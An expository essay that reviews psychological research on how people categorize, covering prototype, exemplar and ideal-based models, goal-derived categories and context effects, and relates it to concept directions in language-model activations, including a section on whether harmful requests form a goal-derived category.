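Psychologists began studying rules like these in the 1950s. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had adults work out a hidden rule from examples that did or did not fit it. People usually chose efficient strategies when the rule was a conjunction, such as "red and square". When it was a disjunction, such as "red or square", they became inefficient and confused, and typically kept using strategies suited to conjunctions.

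An example shows why those strategies fail. If the rule is "red and square", a person can start from a red square and change one feature at a time. Changing either the colour or the shape makes the card stop fitting the rule, which shows that both matter. But if the rule is "red or square", a blue square and a red circle both still fit, so neither feature appears to matter. The person has to start from a card that does not fit, such as a blue circle, and see which changes make it fit.

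In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn gave rule-finding problems of this kind to cooperating groups. On all five measures of performance, conjunctions were the easiest rules and exclusive disjunctions (one feature or the other, but not both) were the hardest. "Striped" is an exclusive disjunction in the planar example, because the striped animals are those that are predators or live on the savanna, but not both. Groups did better with rules of the form "both features or neither", which divide the cards in the same way but with the labels swapped. So the difficulty must depend at least partly on which half of the cards people are looking for.

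Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) compared categories more systematically. They used eight items that varied in size (large or small), color (black or white) and shape (triangle or square), and divided them into two categories of four. There are 70 ways to choose four items from eight, but these reduce to six types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role or which category has which label. In Type I, a single feature, such as color, determines the category. Type II is an exclusive disjunction. For example, one category contains black squares and white triangles, and the other contains white squares and black triangles, regardless of size. Types III, IV and V all require attention to three features. A Type IV category could contain every item that has at least two of the properties large, black and square. In Type VI, changing any one feature moves an item to the other category.

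If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, the difference of means is zero for Types II and VI. For Type IV it is (1, 1, 1), and assigning each item to the nearer centroid classifies all eight correctly. Someone who learned by comparing items with averages should therefore master Type IV and fail to learn Type II. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) explain in *REFRESH* that similarity judgements also predict that Type II will be harder than Types III to V. But the people in the experiment learned Type II faster than Types III to V. Type I was the easiest and Type VI the hardest. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, found the same order with much richer data.

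This does not really conflict with Bruner and colleagues, who compared disjunctions with conjunctions. Those rules don't divide eight items evenly, so they are not among the six types. The usual explanation for the advantage of Type II is selective attention, since a person who ignores size has four distinct things to learn instead of eight. Ignoring size does not help a centroid, however, because black squares and white triangles are still at opposite corners and their average is still in the middle.

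The well-known advantage of Type II does not always appear. Sanborn and colleagues review experiments in which it disappeared when the features were hue and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. In an experiment with shape, size and colour, Type II was reliably easier than Type IV only when shape was the irrelevant feature. Children aged three, five and eight were all worse than adults at Type II, although the five- and eight-year-olds learned Type I as well as adults did.

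### Large wooden spoons and small metal ones

Everyday categories can have a similar layout. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, collected typicality ratings for 20 nouns from 25 students. For spoons, one group rated how typical wooden and metal spoons are as large spoons and as small spoons. Another group rated how typical large and small spoons are as wooden spoons and as metal spoons. The order of the adjectives made little difference, so the ratings from the two groups can be averaged:

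| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 7.74 | 2.44 |
| Metal | 4.68 | 7.44 |

Medin and Shoben's explanation is that people use wooden spoons mostly for stirring, especially when they don't want to scratch a pan, but use metal spoons for both stirring and eating. Wooden spoons therefore tend to be large, while metal spoons can be large or small.

No single prototype can produce this pattern if the distance to it is the sum of a part for material and a part for size. With such a distance, the material closer to the prototype is closer at every size, so if metal spoons are the better small spoons, they must also be the better large spoons. In the ratings, metal spoons score 5.00 points higher than wooden ones among small spoons but 3.06 points lower among large ones. Changing the weights of size and material would not help, because the sign of the difference changes with size. The ratings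 for 19 of the 20 nouns violated this rule.

For the category "spoon", students rated small spoons more typical than large ones (7.58 against 5.42) and metal spoons more typical than wooden ones (7.54 against 4.77). Small wooden spoons are nevertheless the least typical of the four combinations of size and material, so combining the two preferences would wrongly rank them above large wooden spoons.

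Medin and Shoben aimed the study at a theory in which an adjective such as "large" changes only a concept's size. They then extended the criticism to prototype models in general. A defender of prototypes could answer that people have one prototype for large spoons and another for small ones. That would account for the ratings, but it would still mean that a single average for all spoons is not enough.

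An average also leaves out how much a property matters. In another of their experiments, 23 of 24 students judged that at most one banana in a hundred is straight, and 23 of 24 judged the same of boomerangs. A separate group rated, from 0 to 10, how far a straight banana would still be a banana and a straight boomerang still a boomerang. The ratings were 3.79 for the banana and 1.14 for the boomerang. A centroid built from feature frequencies would treat curvature the same in both categories.

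### Prototype, exemplar and multiple-prototype models

A prototype model represents a category by one central point, usually the average of its examples. An exemplar model stores every example and has no summary at all. A multiple-prototype model groups the examples into clusters and stores the centre of each. Vanpaemel and Navarro (2007), in *Representational Shifts During Category Learning*, show that all of these can be versions of one formula. If a category $C$ has $q$ stored points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_q$, the similarity of an item $x$ to the category is

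$$S(x, C) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} w_j\, e^{-\lambda\, d(x,\mu_j)}, \qquad d(x,\mu_j) = \Big(\sum_k \omega_k\, |x_k - \mu_{jk}|^r\Big)^{1/r}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of the category's examples that the stored point stands for, $\lambda$ sets how steeply similarity falls with distance, and $\omega_k$ is the attention that a person gives to dimension $k$. The exponent $r$ is usually 1 for features that people can attend to separately, such as size and colour, and 2 for those they can't. A prototype model has $q = 1$, and an exemplar model has one stored point for each example. To choose between two categories, all the models use the same rule:

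$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{S(x,A)}{S(x,A) + S(x,B)}.$$

The models make very different predictions for the striped animals. With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, $\lambda = 1$, $r = 1$ and an attention weight of 1 on each axis, the similarities to "striped" are:

| Item | One prototype | Exemplars or two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger or zebra | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Lion or cow | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Imaginary animal at (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.14 |

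With a single prototype, the best example of "striped" is an animal that doesn't exist, and the model can't distinguish a tiger from a cow. The prototype for "plain" is at the same point, so the choice rule gives every animal a 50% chance of being called striped. With exemplars or two prototypes, the chance is 79% for tigers and zebras and 21% for lions and cows. Both models give the same predictions here because every tiger is at the same point. When the tigers are spread out, an exemplar model uses each one's position, while a two-prototype model uses only their centre.

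Unequal sampling harms models with several stored points less than it harms a difference of means. If only 20% of the striped examples are zebras, a zebra's similarity to "striped" falls to 0.21, which is still above the 0.14 for lions and cows. It drops below theirs only when zebras make up less than about 12% of the striped examples.

These advantages depend on similarity falling steeply enough with distance. With $\lambda = 0.1$, distant examples count almost as much as near ones. A tiger's similarity to "striped" is then 0.84 and a cow's is 0.82, so an exemplar model can barely distinguish the tiger from the cow, even though it stores every example.

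The point has a practical side, because researchers have applied the exemplar formula to patterns of activation in the brain. Davis and Poldrack, in *Quantifying the Internal Structure of Categories Using a Neural Typicality Measure*, scanned people as they sorted drawings of birds into categories they had just learned. They defined the neural typicality of an item $i$ as

$$\mathrm{typ}(i) = \sum_{j} e^{-d_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{corr}(b_i, b_j)}{2},$$

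where $b_i$ is the activation pattern for that item and the sum runs over the other members of its category. In several visual and temporal regions of the brain, this measure correlated with how typical people thought each bird was. (The birds they found most typical were exaggerated ones rather than average ones, much as ideals set typicality in some other categories.)

Someone could compute the same measure for a neural network, but it would be a poor choice for a category with several clusters. The distance $d_{ij}$ never exceeds 1, so similarity never falls below 0.37. If a category has two equally large clusters, and patterns correlate perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters, a member's average similarity to the category is about 0.80. A pattern midway between the clusters has a correlation of 0.71 with every member and an average similarity of 0.86, so the measure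 would rank it as more typical than any actual member. Making similarity fall more steeply with distance would correct this.

Multiple-prototype models have to settle how many clusters a category gets. The rational model of categorization, on which Sanborn and colleagues build their own model, lets the examples decide. Before taking into account what the $n$-th item looks like, it gives these probabilities for where the item belongs:

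$$P(\text{existing cluster } k) = \frac{M_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}.$$

$M_k$ is the number of items already in cluster $k$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes new clusters more likely. If the first nine animals are tigers in one cluster and $\alpha = 1$, the tenth has a 90% chance of joining them and a 10% chance of starting a new cluster, before its features are considered. A new cluster becomes the better explanation if those features are more than nine times as probable under a new cluster as under the tiger cluster, which could easily be true of a zebra but would not be true of a slightly unusual tiger.

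Medin and Shoben preferred stored examples to a prototype, since a person can work out that wooden spoons are usually large by recalling some wooden spoons. But they doubted that examples were enough. When students picked the most similar pair among white, gray and black, 73% chose white and gray for hair, while 57% chose gray and black for clouds. Medin and Shoben argued that the choices differ because people know that hair turns gray and then white with age, and that gray and black clouds both bring storms. None of the similarity formulas above includes such causal knowledge.

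### Early and late in learning

People sometimes behave as if a category with several clusters had a single centre. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, showed 48 students patterns of coloured rectangles, presented as paintings by one artist. The patterns varied in three dimensions, each with ten levels. For half the students, values near the ends of each dimension were common and values in the middle were rare. Each extreme level appeared about 29% of the time, and the two middle levels together less than 0.1%. Because the dimensions varied independently, the category had eight clusters, one at each corner of a cube, and almost nothing in the centre.

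After 20 examples, these students were most inclined to accept patterns from the middle of the range, which the artist almost never painted. After 150 examples, they showed no clear preference for the middle or the ends. In a second experiment, eight students saw 600 examples over four sessions, and their answers came to match the true distribution. Students whose category had a single peak learned its general shape from 20 examples.

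Flannagan and colleagues concluded that people start out expecting one peak and give up that expectation as evidence accumulates. They also considered whether people remember sizes imprecisely, so that memories of small and large values overlap in the middle and create a false peak. Two further experiments support the explanation based on expectations, because people learned a category with several clusters more easily after a category that was multimodal or skewed than after one with a normal distribution. The number of examples can't fully explain when people give up the expectation, though, because the students in the four-session experiment were already following the true distribution in their first session, after the same 150 examples that had left the earlier group undecided. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that signing up for four days may have made these students more willing to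 concentrate.

Smith and Minda (1998) defended prototypes on similar grounds in *Prototypes in the Mist*. They argued that the experiments favouring exemplar models had mostly used small categories, with about four items each, and had measured performance only after long training. Both conditions make it easy to memorise individual items. They instead used categories of seven six-letter nonsense words and tracked learning from the start. In one version, each category had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype.

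In a run of 560 trials, the prototype model fitted people's answers better at first, with an average squared error of 0.47 compared with 0.56 for the exemplar model. By the end the exemplar model fitted much better, with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.65 for the prototype model. For more than 200 trials, people put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put the normal words in the right one, even though by the end of that period they had seen each exception 16 times and been corrected after each mistake. Their early answers resemble the 80–20 vector, which treats zebras as though they weren't striped.

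The advantage of prototypes depended on the kind of category. With categories of four short words that were hard to tell apart, the prototype model had no lead even early on, and it finished far behind (0.73 against 0.13 in the version that no linear rule could solve). The case where the prototype model succeeded involved one main cluster with a single exception, so it supports using a prototype for categories that mostly form one cluster but is weak support for averaging two large clusters.

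Researchers also disagree about what people do early in learning. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* found that people first generalised from single informative features, as if following simple rules, and only later as if comparing new items with stored examples. Smith and Minda had checked for rule use in their own data. For the categories with exceptions, even the best rule based on two letters had an average error of 1.14, compared with about 0.50 for the prototype model. Both results may be right, since no single letter in Smith and Minda's words was a fully reliable guide to the category.

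Vanpaemel and Navarro reanalysed two of Smith and Minda's experiments and included models between the prototype and exemplar extremes. For the larger categories, the best model at the start of learning had one cluster for each of the two categories, and the best model at the end had 12 clusters in total, out of a possible 14. The number rose steadily in between, although comparing only the two extremes had suggested a sudden switch. They analysed the largest group of people with similar learning curves, so others may have learned differently. If they are right, the number of clusters that best describes how a person represents a category depends on how much experience the person has with its members, as well as on the category itself.

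## Categories defined by a goal

In both prototype and exemplar models, how well an item fits a category depends on its similarity to the category's members or to an average of them. That makes sense for birds but less sense for the things a person would take from home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, argued that people construct categories like this one to achieve goals. The members of a goal-derived category belong together because of a purpose. An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that someone makes up for the occasion and has not yet established in memory. "Things to pack in a suitcase" may be ad hoc for a first-time traveller but familiar to a flight attendant.

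### Cutting across features that go together

Some features tend to occur together. An animal with feathers, for example, is much more likely to fly and build nests than to have gills. Categories such as birds and fish follow these correlations, so their members share many features with one another and few with outsiders. According to Barsalou, ad hoc categories cut across these correlations. In the category of things to save from a burning house, a dog has far more in common with other mammals, most of which are outside the category, than with a stereo that belongs to it. On a map of similarities, many of a member's nearest neighbours would therefore be non-members.

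Barsalou supported this claim with examples and said the paper did not test it. The claim was also part of the paper's definition, which counted a category as ad hoc only if it violated these correlations and most people rarely thought of it. Other goal-derived categories may violate the correlations much less. Hunting weapons, for example, resemble one another in many ways.

Barsalou tested whether some members of an ad hoc category are better examples than others. People in the first experiment received eight categories, including "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head", each with a short passage that set the scene. They sorted six items into members and non-members, then ranked all six by how good a member each was. Barsalou found that differences in typicality were as salient in ad hoc categories as in common ones.

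Ad hoc categories differed from common categories in the strength of their associations in memory. The name of an ad hoc category was a weaker cue to its members, and the members were weaker cues to the category. Few people who see a dog, a stereo and a blanket will think of a fire. If a network's activations are similar in this respect, a researcher who averaged them for the words "dog", "stereo" and "blanket" without context would learn more about household objects than about emergencies.

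### Ideals, averages and frequency

Barsalou's next paper, *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (1985), examined three possible sources of these differences in typicality. The first was central tendency, the average or most common properties of the members. The second was the ideal, the property a member should have to serve the category's goal best. Ideals are often extreme and rare. The ideal diet food has no calories, for example, but hardly any food meets that standard. The third was frequency of instantiation, or how often people come across an item as a member of the category. This differs from general familiarity, since people are familiar with towels but rarely come across them as birthday presents.

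The first experiment covered nine taxonomic categories, such as vegetables, and nine goal-derived categories, such as foods not to eat on a diet. Barsalou collected typicality ratings for the members and compared them with several other measures. Central tendency was measured as an item's average similarity to the other members, which is a form of family resemblance. To measure ideals, Barsalou picked one relevant dimension per category in advance, such as the number of calories, and had people rate every item on it. People also rated how often each item occurs as a member of its category and how familiar it is in general. Familiarity was not a useful predictor of typicality.

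These measures overlap, so Barsalou computed partial correlations, which show how closely a measure tracks typicality after removing what the other measures can account for:

| | Central tendency | Ideals | Frequency of instantiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic categories | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Goal-derived categories | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Before this adjustment, central tendency correlated with typicality at 0.38 in the goal-derived categories. Almost all of that correlation came from what central tendency shared with ideals and frequency. Someone who measured only similarity would have missed this and concluded that average members are somewhat better examples.

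Ideals mattered about equally in both kinds of category, but central tendency was the best predictor for taxonomic categories and nearly useless for goal-derived ones.

The figure for ideals may well be too low, because Barsalou used a single hand-picked ideal for each category. In a later study, 25 students listed the ideal characteristics of ten such categories and agreed on between 3 and 13 per category. The correlations in the table are also averages, and the measures that predicted typicality varied between categories. Correlations between ratings also can't show that ideals cause typicality.

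### The same people under two labels

Barsalou's second experiment addressed causation by changing the category's name while keeping the examples fixed. Participants learned about two groups of people from descriptions of their spare-time activities. Everyone in one group jogged, some more often than others, and members also tended to share several activities unrelated to exercise. Some participants learned that the joggers were physical education teachers, while others learned that the same people were "Q programmers", a label unrelated to jogging.

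Participants who had learned the first label thought that frequent joggers were better examples, and the number of common activities a person shared with the group made little difference. Those who had learned the programming label ignored how often someone jogged and thought that people who shared more of the common activities were better examples.

Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, repeated the experiment with 65 students. Jogging frequency again affected typicality only when the label made it relevant, but shared activities affected typicality under both labels, though much less for the physical education teachers. A relevant goal therefore seems to make typicality depend on an ideal and to weaken the effect of central tendency without always eliminating it.

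A method that derives typicality from the examples alone cannot match both sets of judgements in this experiment. The individuals and their activities were the same under both labels, so their centroid was the same, and so was the ranking by distance to it. The method also needs information about the goal, either from the choice of counterexamples or from activations that already reflect the label.

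### An ideal as a direction

Barsalou had to choose the ideals by hand. Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, proposed a model that finds them from the data. It places a category's members on a map of their similarities and looks for a direction $v$ along which members become more typical. The typicality of a member at position $x$ is its projection on that direction:

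$$T(x) = \frac{x \cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

In a prototype model, typicality falls with distance from the average in any direction, whereas in the ideal dimension model it keeps rising the further a member lies in the ideal direction.

The two models are more closely related than they look. Suppose that $u$ is a direction of length 1, and put a prototype at $Ru$, a long way out along it. For large $R$,

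$$\|x - Ru\| \approx R - x\cdot u,$$

so ranking members by closeness to this remote prototype is the same as ranking them by projection on $u$. An ideal of this kind is a prototype that lies beyond all the actual members.

Voorspoels and colleagues compared their model with a prototype model and an exemplar model on 11 taxonomic categories and 10 ad hoc ones, including wedding gifts, things to take to the beach and ways of travelling between Brussels and London. About 30 people rated the typicality of each category's members. The researchers averaged each model's fit over all its possible parameter settings, so that a flexible model could not score best merely because one setting happened to fit.

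For seven of the ten ad hoc categories, the evidence strongly favoured the ideal dimension model. The exemplar model did best for hunting weapons, which Voorspoels and colleagues suggest may be a well-established category. No model explained typicality well for "things used to bake an apple pie", and the results for "things to take to the beach" depended on how many dimensions the map had. The exemplar model did best for eight of the nine taxonomic categories that gave consistent results, with birds as the exception. The prototype model was hardly ever competitive in either group.

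Part of the difference between the taxonomic and ad hoc categories could come from how their maps were made. For the taxonomic categories, people had rated the similarity of each pair of members directly. Voorspoels and colleagues thought that this would make little sense for pairs such as tissues and candy, so they had people sort the members of ad hoc categories into piles and counted how often two items shared a pile. The model also uses whichever direction best fits the typicality ratings. Its success therefore shows that a useful direction exists, but whether that direction corresponds to the goal still has to be checked.

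### Averages that move away from their rivals

Ideals may not always need a purpose. In *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, Davis and Love (2008) argued that people can form them simply by learning to tell categories apart. Their model stores one centre for each category. If a fairly light meal activates the centre for non-diet foods, this counts as an error, and the model moves that centre away from the meal. After many such corrections, the two centres are farther apart than the categories' true averages, and extreme foods have become the best examples.

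To test the idea, Davis and Love taught students to classify rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a small line. On each dimension, the averages of contrasting categories were 6 millimetres apart. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed on one of the dimensions. When asked to draw the average member of a category, they exaggerated that dimension by 1.7 millimetres, away from the contrasting category. They also rated more extreme rectangles as more typical. On the dimension they didn't need, their drawings shifted 0.7 millimetres the other way, which the model does not predict.

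This kind of exaggeration moves the two averages apart along the line that joins them, without changing the line's direction. A researcher would therefore get the same difference-of-means direction from the students' exaggerated averages as from the true ones, although the averages themselves would differ.

### Distance rewards the average and projection rewards the extreme

These results suggest that a direction in a network's activation space could capture an ideal that a centroid misses. This is an inference, because the experiments concern people's judgements and maps of similarity, and a network may represent the same items differently. But a simple model shows how a direction could capture such an ideal.

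Suppose household objects vary in 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One feature is value, and the category "things to save from a fire" consists of the most valuable 10%. The average member has a value of 1.75, the average non-member has a value of −0.20, and both are at 0 on every other feature. Subtracting the non-member centroid from the member centroid gives a vector that points exactly along the value axis. An object with a value of 3 scores higher on this vector than one with a value of 1.75, which matches how someone trying to limit their losses would rank them.

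Ranking the members by distance to their own centroid gives a very different result. If two objects are otherwise identical, the one with a value of 1.75 ranks above the one with a value of 3. Value hardly affects the ranking, since it contributes less than 0.2% of the members' average squared distance from the centroid. Objects of ordinary size, colour and weight would therefore rank as the best things to save.

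The difference of means does less well when the ideal is correlated with other features. If the features follow a joint bell curve with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and membership depends on whether $w \cdot x$ exceeds some threshold, then

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- \propto \Sigma w.$$

For example, suppose value and weight have a correlation of 0.6. The difference of means now points along (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). An object of average value that is 2 standard deviations heavier than average scores 1.2, the same as an object of average weight whose value is 1.2 standard deviations above average. Multiplying the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would recover the ideal in this model, but this requires a good estimate of the covariance.

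As with the striped animals, the result also depends on the counterexamples. Contrasting the category with lines of poetry would mostly separate objects from poems. Some ideals also lie in the middle of a scale, such as the size of a good suitcase, and no straight direction can rank both extremes below the middle. Finally, typicality in Barsalou's goal-derived categories had its highest partial correlation with frequency of instantiation, which neither a centroid nor an ideal direction necessarily reflects.

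### What the average is still good for

The best example of a category is not always the best guide to its other members. If sparrows like a new kind of birdseed, people readily infer that other birds will too, but they are less willing to infer this from vultures. Psychologists had attributed this difference to typicality, but typical birds are also average birds, so Rein and colleagues looked at categories whose typical members are not average.

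They used 12 categories whose members play a role in relation to something else, such as predator, guest and gift, and 12 ordinary kinds of artifact, such as chair and bicycle. For each category, they had one description of an ideal member and one of an average member. The ideal predator, for instance, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. Forty-six students rated how good an example each description was, then estimated what percentage of the rest of the category would share an unspecified "property X" with it. Both scales had 11 points:

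| | Average member | Ideal member |
|---|---|---|
| Role categories: good example | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Role categories: basis for generalising | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Artifacts: good example | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Artifacts: basis for generalising | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Ideals had only a small advantage as examples of role categories, and only in 8 of the 12 categories. Yet students preferred to generalise from the average member in 11 of the 12. In the experiment with the joggers, frequent jogging made someone a better example of a physical education teacher but had no effect on generalisation, which depended only on shared activities.

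A centroid may therefore be useful for a goal-derived category even when it is a poor guide to typicality. A researcher can use the average predator to infer what else is likely to be true of a randomly chosen predator, but would need the ideal to learn which properties make a predator more typical.

### Several goals under one name

Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2015), in *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, point out that people may apply different criteria to the same category. When choosing what to save from a fire, one person might try to limit the financial loss and another to preserve souvenirs. Two people who both care about money may still have different standards, so one might risk going back for anything worth \$500 and the other only for something worth \$1,000.

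Their model, which comes from the theory of educational testing, separates these two kinds of disagreement. If person $i$ belongs to group $g$, the probability that they select object $o$ is

$$P(\text{select}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_g(\beta_{go} - \theta_i)}}.$$

Here $\beta_{go}$ is how well the object meets the group's criterion, $\theta_i$ is the person's standard, and $\alpha_g$ determines how sharply the probability rises once an object exceeds that standard. Each criterion gives its own ranking of the objects, and people who share a criterion differ only in where they set the cutoff. The model is not given the group memberships or the criteria in advance.

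Verheyen and colleagues asked 254 students to select the members of ten goal-derived categories. Their model needed only one group of students for four of the categories, including things to take to the beach, and two or three groups for the other six. In two of these six, things to put in a car and wedding gifts, the extra groups included students whose choices followed no clear pattern. The model found distinct criteria in the other four of these six.

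The burning house was one of them. The larger group was more likely to save letters, pictures and heirlooms, and its choices followed ratings of how important and valuable the objects were. The smaller group more often saved clothing, car keys and a mobile phone, and its choices followed ratings of necessity. For travel between Brussels and London, one group favoured comfort and the other speed. For "things not to eat or drink when on a diet", the two groups' choices related to high calorie content in opposite ways, perhaps because some students overlooked the "not".

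Pooling such groups can produce a criterion that nobody uses. Suppose one group ranks objects only by sentimental value, another only by necessity, and a researcher averages the two directions. A laptop that scores 0.8 on both then gets 1.13, while an irreplaceable photograph (1 on sentiment, 0 on necessity) and car keys (0 on sentiment, 1 on necessity) each get 0.71. The laptop ranks first overall, although neither group ranks it first.

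The same could happen when several people label the examples for a concept vector. A majority vote would hide their disagreement, so a researcher needs the individual labels to find out whether the annotators have different standards or different goals.

### Language models and goal-derived categories

Research on typicality in language models has concentrated on taxonomic categories. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) used Rosch's 1975 ratings for ten categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) added newer ratings of similar categories, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) used Rosch's data again. In such categories, central tendency and typicality largely coincide, so a model could match people's ratings without representing any ideals.

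*Getting Situated* (Edinger and Goldstone, 2022) tested ad hoc categories using 91 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what a clown might carry or what children often lose. The questions were chosen so that their popular answers did not all belong to one ordinary category. The study measured how many of the seven most popular human answers a model could produce. In their first 20 guesses, the best models, from the BERT family, found about two of the seven for taxonomic categories and about one for ad hoc categories. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the low scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

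Comparing types of model is more informative. BERT gives a word a different vector in each context, while the older systems Word2Vec and GloVe give it the same vector everywhere. When Edinger and Goldstone expanded each question into a short scene, the BERT models improved markedly and the older systems hardly improved. This fits the idea that a model needs information about the goal to represent a goal-derived category. But they counted correct answers and did not test which members were the best examples.

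Other related work leaves the question open. In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, 2025), language models play a word game in which one side gives a clue that covers several target words and the other side guesses them. The clue forms a category on the spot, but no goal outside the game makes one target better than another. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which studies image models, cites Barsalou and opens with the example of garage sales, but its experiments use categories such as actions, locations, moods, colours and shapes.

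*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked a language model to rate items separately as average, ideal and typical members of their categories. One item scored 1 as an average member and 7 as an ideal one, and its combined typicality score was 6.67. Another scored 0 as average and 4.5 as ideal, but only 1.33 for typicality. Ideals can therefore dominate a model's judgements in some cases and not in others. These results describe the model's answers and don't show how its activations are arranged.

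A direct test could reuse the categories from Voorspoels and colleagues, which already have human typicality ratings. A researcher would put each item into a sentence that states the goal and record the activations. They would use some of the items to compute a centroid, a difference of means and a direction fitted to ratings of the ideal. They would then compare how well each predicts the typicality of the remaining items, after accounting for how frequent each item is.

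If the inference is right, distance to the centroid should predict typicality reasonably well for taxonomic categories and badly for goal-derived ones, while projection on the fitted direction should predict it for both. If distance works equally well for both kinds of category, the inference is wrong for that model. The researcher should also collect the model's own typicality ratings, since its ideal might differ from people's. Steering could then test whether the model uses the direction. If it does, adding the direction should shift the model's choices towards more extreme members, such as from a fairly valuable object in the house to the most valuable one.

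### Is "harmful request" a goal-derived category?

The answer matters for safety research, which often represents harmful requests by an average or a difference of averages. Harmful requests can reasonably be considered a goal-derived category, because developers group them together to prevent harm and they can otherwise have little in common. One might ask for malware, another for a way to poison someone and a third for help with harassing a colleague. Each also closely resembles requests outside the category. A question about a poison's symptoms could come from a murderer, a nurse or a crime novelist. Similarly, a dog belongs to the category of things to save from a fire, but it resembles other mammals that do not.

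Harmfulness also depends on what someone could do with the answer, which makes it more like a role, such as predator, than a feature, such as having feathers. The clearest examples may be the most dangerous requests, even if they are rare and unlike the average harmful request. People also disagree about the category in both ways Verheyen and colleagues describe. Two companies may both care about physical injury but draw the line at different levels of risk, while a third cares mainly about legal liability.

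On the other hand, harmful requests are hardly an ad hoc category for a model trained on thousands of examples of them. That training could give them a compact representation even if they had none before. A shared label was enough to bring cats and ships together in Yang and colleagues' network, at least at a coarse scale. Harmful requests may also share more features than suggested above. Many mention weapons, drugs or crimes, and those in test datasets are often blunter than innocent questions. A centroid could use these features to detect the test examples well, though it might miss a politely worded request for something dangerous.

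The two positions are compatible if the category is goal-derived for the people who define it but closer to an ordinary category for the model. To test this, a researcher could have people rate requests for severity, similarity to other harmful requests and how clearly they belong to the category, then compare the ratings with the model's activations. Pairs of requests with nearly the same wording but very different consequences would be especially useful, because a direction that represents harm should separate them, whereas an average of surface features should place them close together.

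## Categories whose structure changes with context

Context can change which category something belongs to. The same question about a poison's symptoms may be harmless in a conversation about a detective novel and harmful after the user has described a grudge against a neighbour. Context can also change how good an example something is without changing its membership. A chicken is always a bird, but it is a better example of one in a farmyard than in a forest. In a neural network, context can also move the activations of a category's members even if people's judgements about them stay the same. A language model computes each activation from all the text so far, so some of this movement happens in every conversation.

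A change of context can cause different problems for a centroid, depending on what changes. When membership changes, some of the examples averaged to produce the centroid no longer belong to the category. When only typicality changes, the examples still belong, but their distance from the centroid may be a worse measure of how typical they are. When the network's activations change, the examples may be as typical as before, but the old centroid no longer matches their average activation.

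### From cup to bowl

In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov studied how category membership changes. He showed people drawings of containers, some hard to name, and asked what each one was called. One series began with an ordinary cup shape and grew wider. He also asked people to imagine the containers holding coffee or mashed potatoes. They called a wide container a bowl more often when they imagined potatoes in it than when they imagined coffee.

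Labov turned the results into a formula. Suppose a container is $1 + r$ times as wide as it is deep. People consistently call it a cup if $r$ is below some limit $r_b$. Above that limit, the probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at $r_t$:

$$P(\text{cup}) = \frac{r_t - r}{r_t - r_b}, \qquad r_b = \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

Each feature that is present, such as a handle or a saucer, adds its own weight $\alpha_i$ to the limit $r_b$. Two of the features are use for liquid food and use for hot liquid food, so a container has both when it holds coffee and neither when it holds mashed potatoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r_t = 1.5$ and the visible features put $r_b$ at 0.3. A container 1.9 times as wide as it is deep then has a 50% chance of being a cup. If coffee raises $r_b$ to 0.7, the chance rises to 75%.

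The container's shape and its distance from the average cup are the same in both cases. Narrower containers are also better candidates for "cup" in both contexts. So a detector based on shape could keep the same direction but would need a different cutoff for each context.

### Coffee, tea and milk

Typicality can change more thoroughly than this. In *The Effect of Context on the Structure of Categories* (1983), Roth and Shoben had people read sentences such as "During the midmorning break the two secretaries gossiped as they drank the beverage" and then rate, on a nine-point scale, how well various drinks fitted their idea of the beverage. For this sentence, the drinks ranked coffee, tea, milk. For a sentence about a truck driver having a beverage and a donut at a truck stop, they ranked coffee, milk, tea. Dieciuc and Folstein report in *Typicality* (2018) that ratings made without a sentence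 did not predict ratings made with one.

The truck stop result is hard to explain if context only moves the prototype. Coffee was the best example there, and milk ranked above tea, even though tea is more like coffee than milk is. Placing the prototype at the best example in each context and ranking the other drinks by similarity to it would wrongly put tea above milk.

In *The Instability of Graded Structure* (1987), Barsalou reported that American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, but rated swans and peacocks as highly typical when they imagined a Chinese one. He also found that people agreed with one another much less than earlier research had suggested. According to Scott's summary in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (2003), the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups.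 When people rated the same items again, after delays of up to a month, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at about 0.80.

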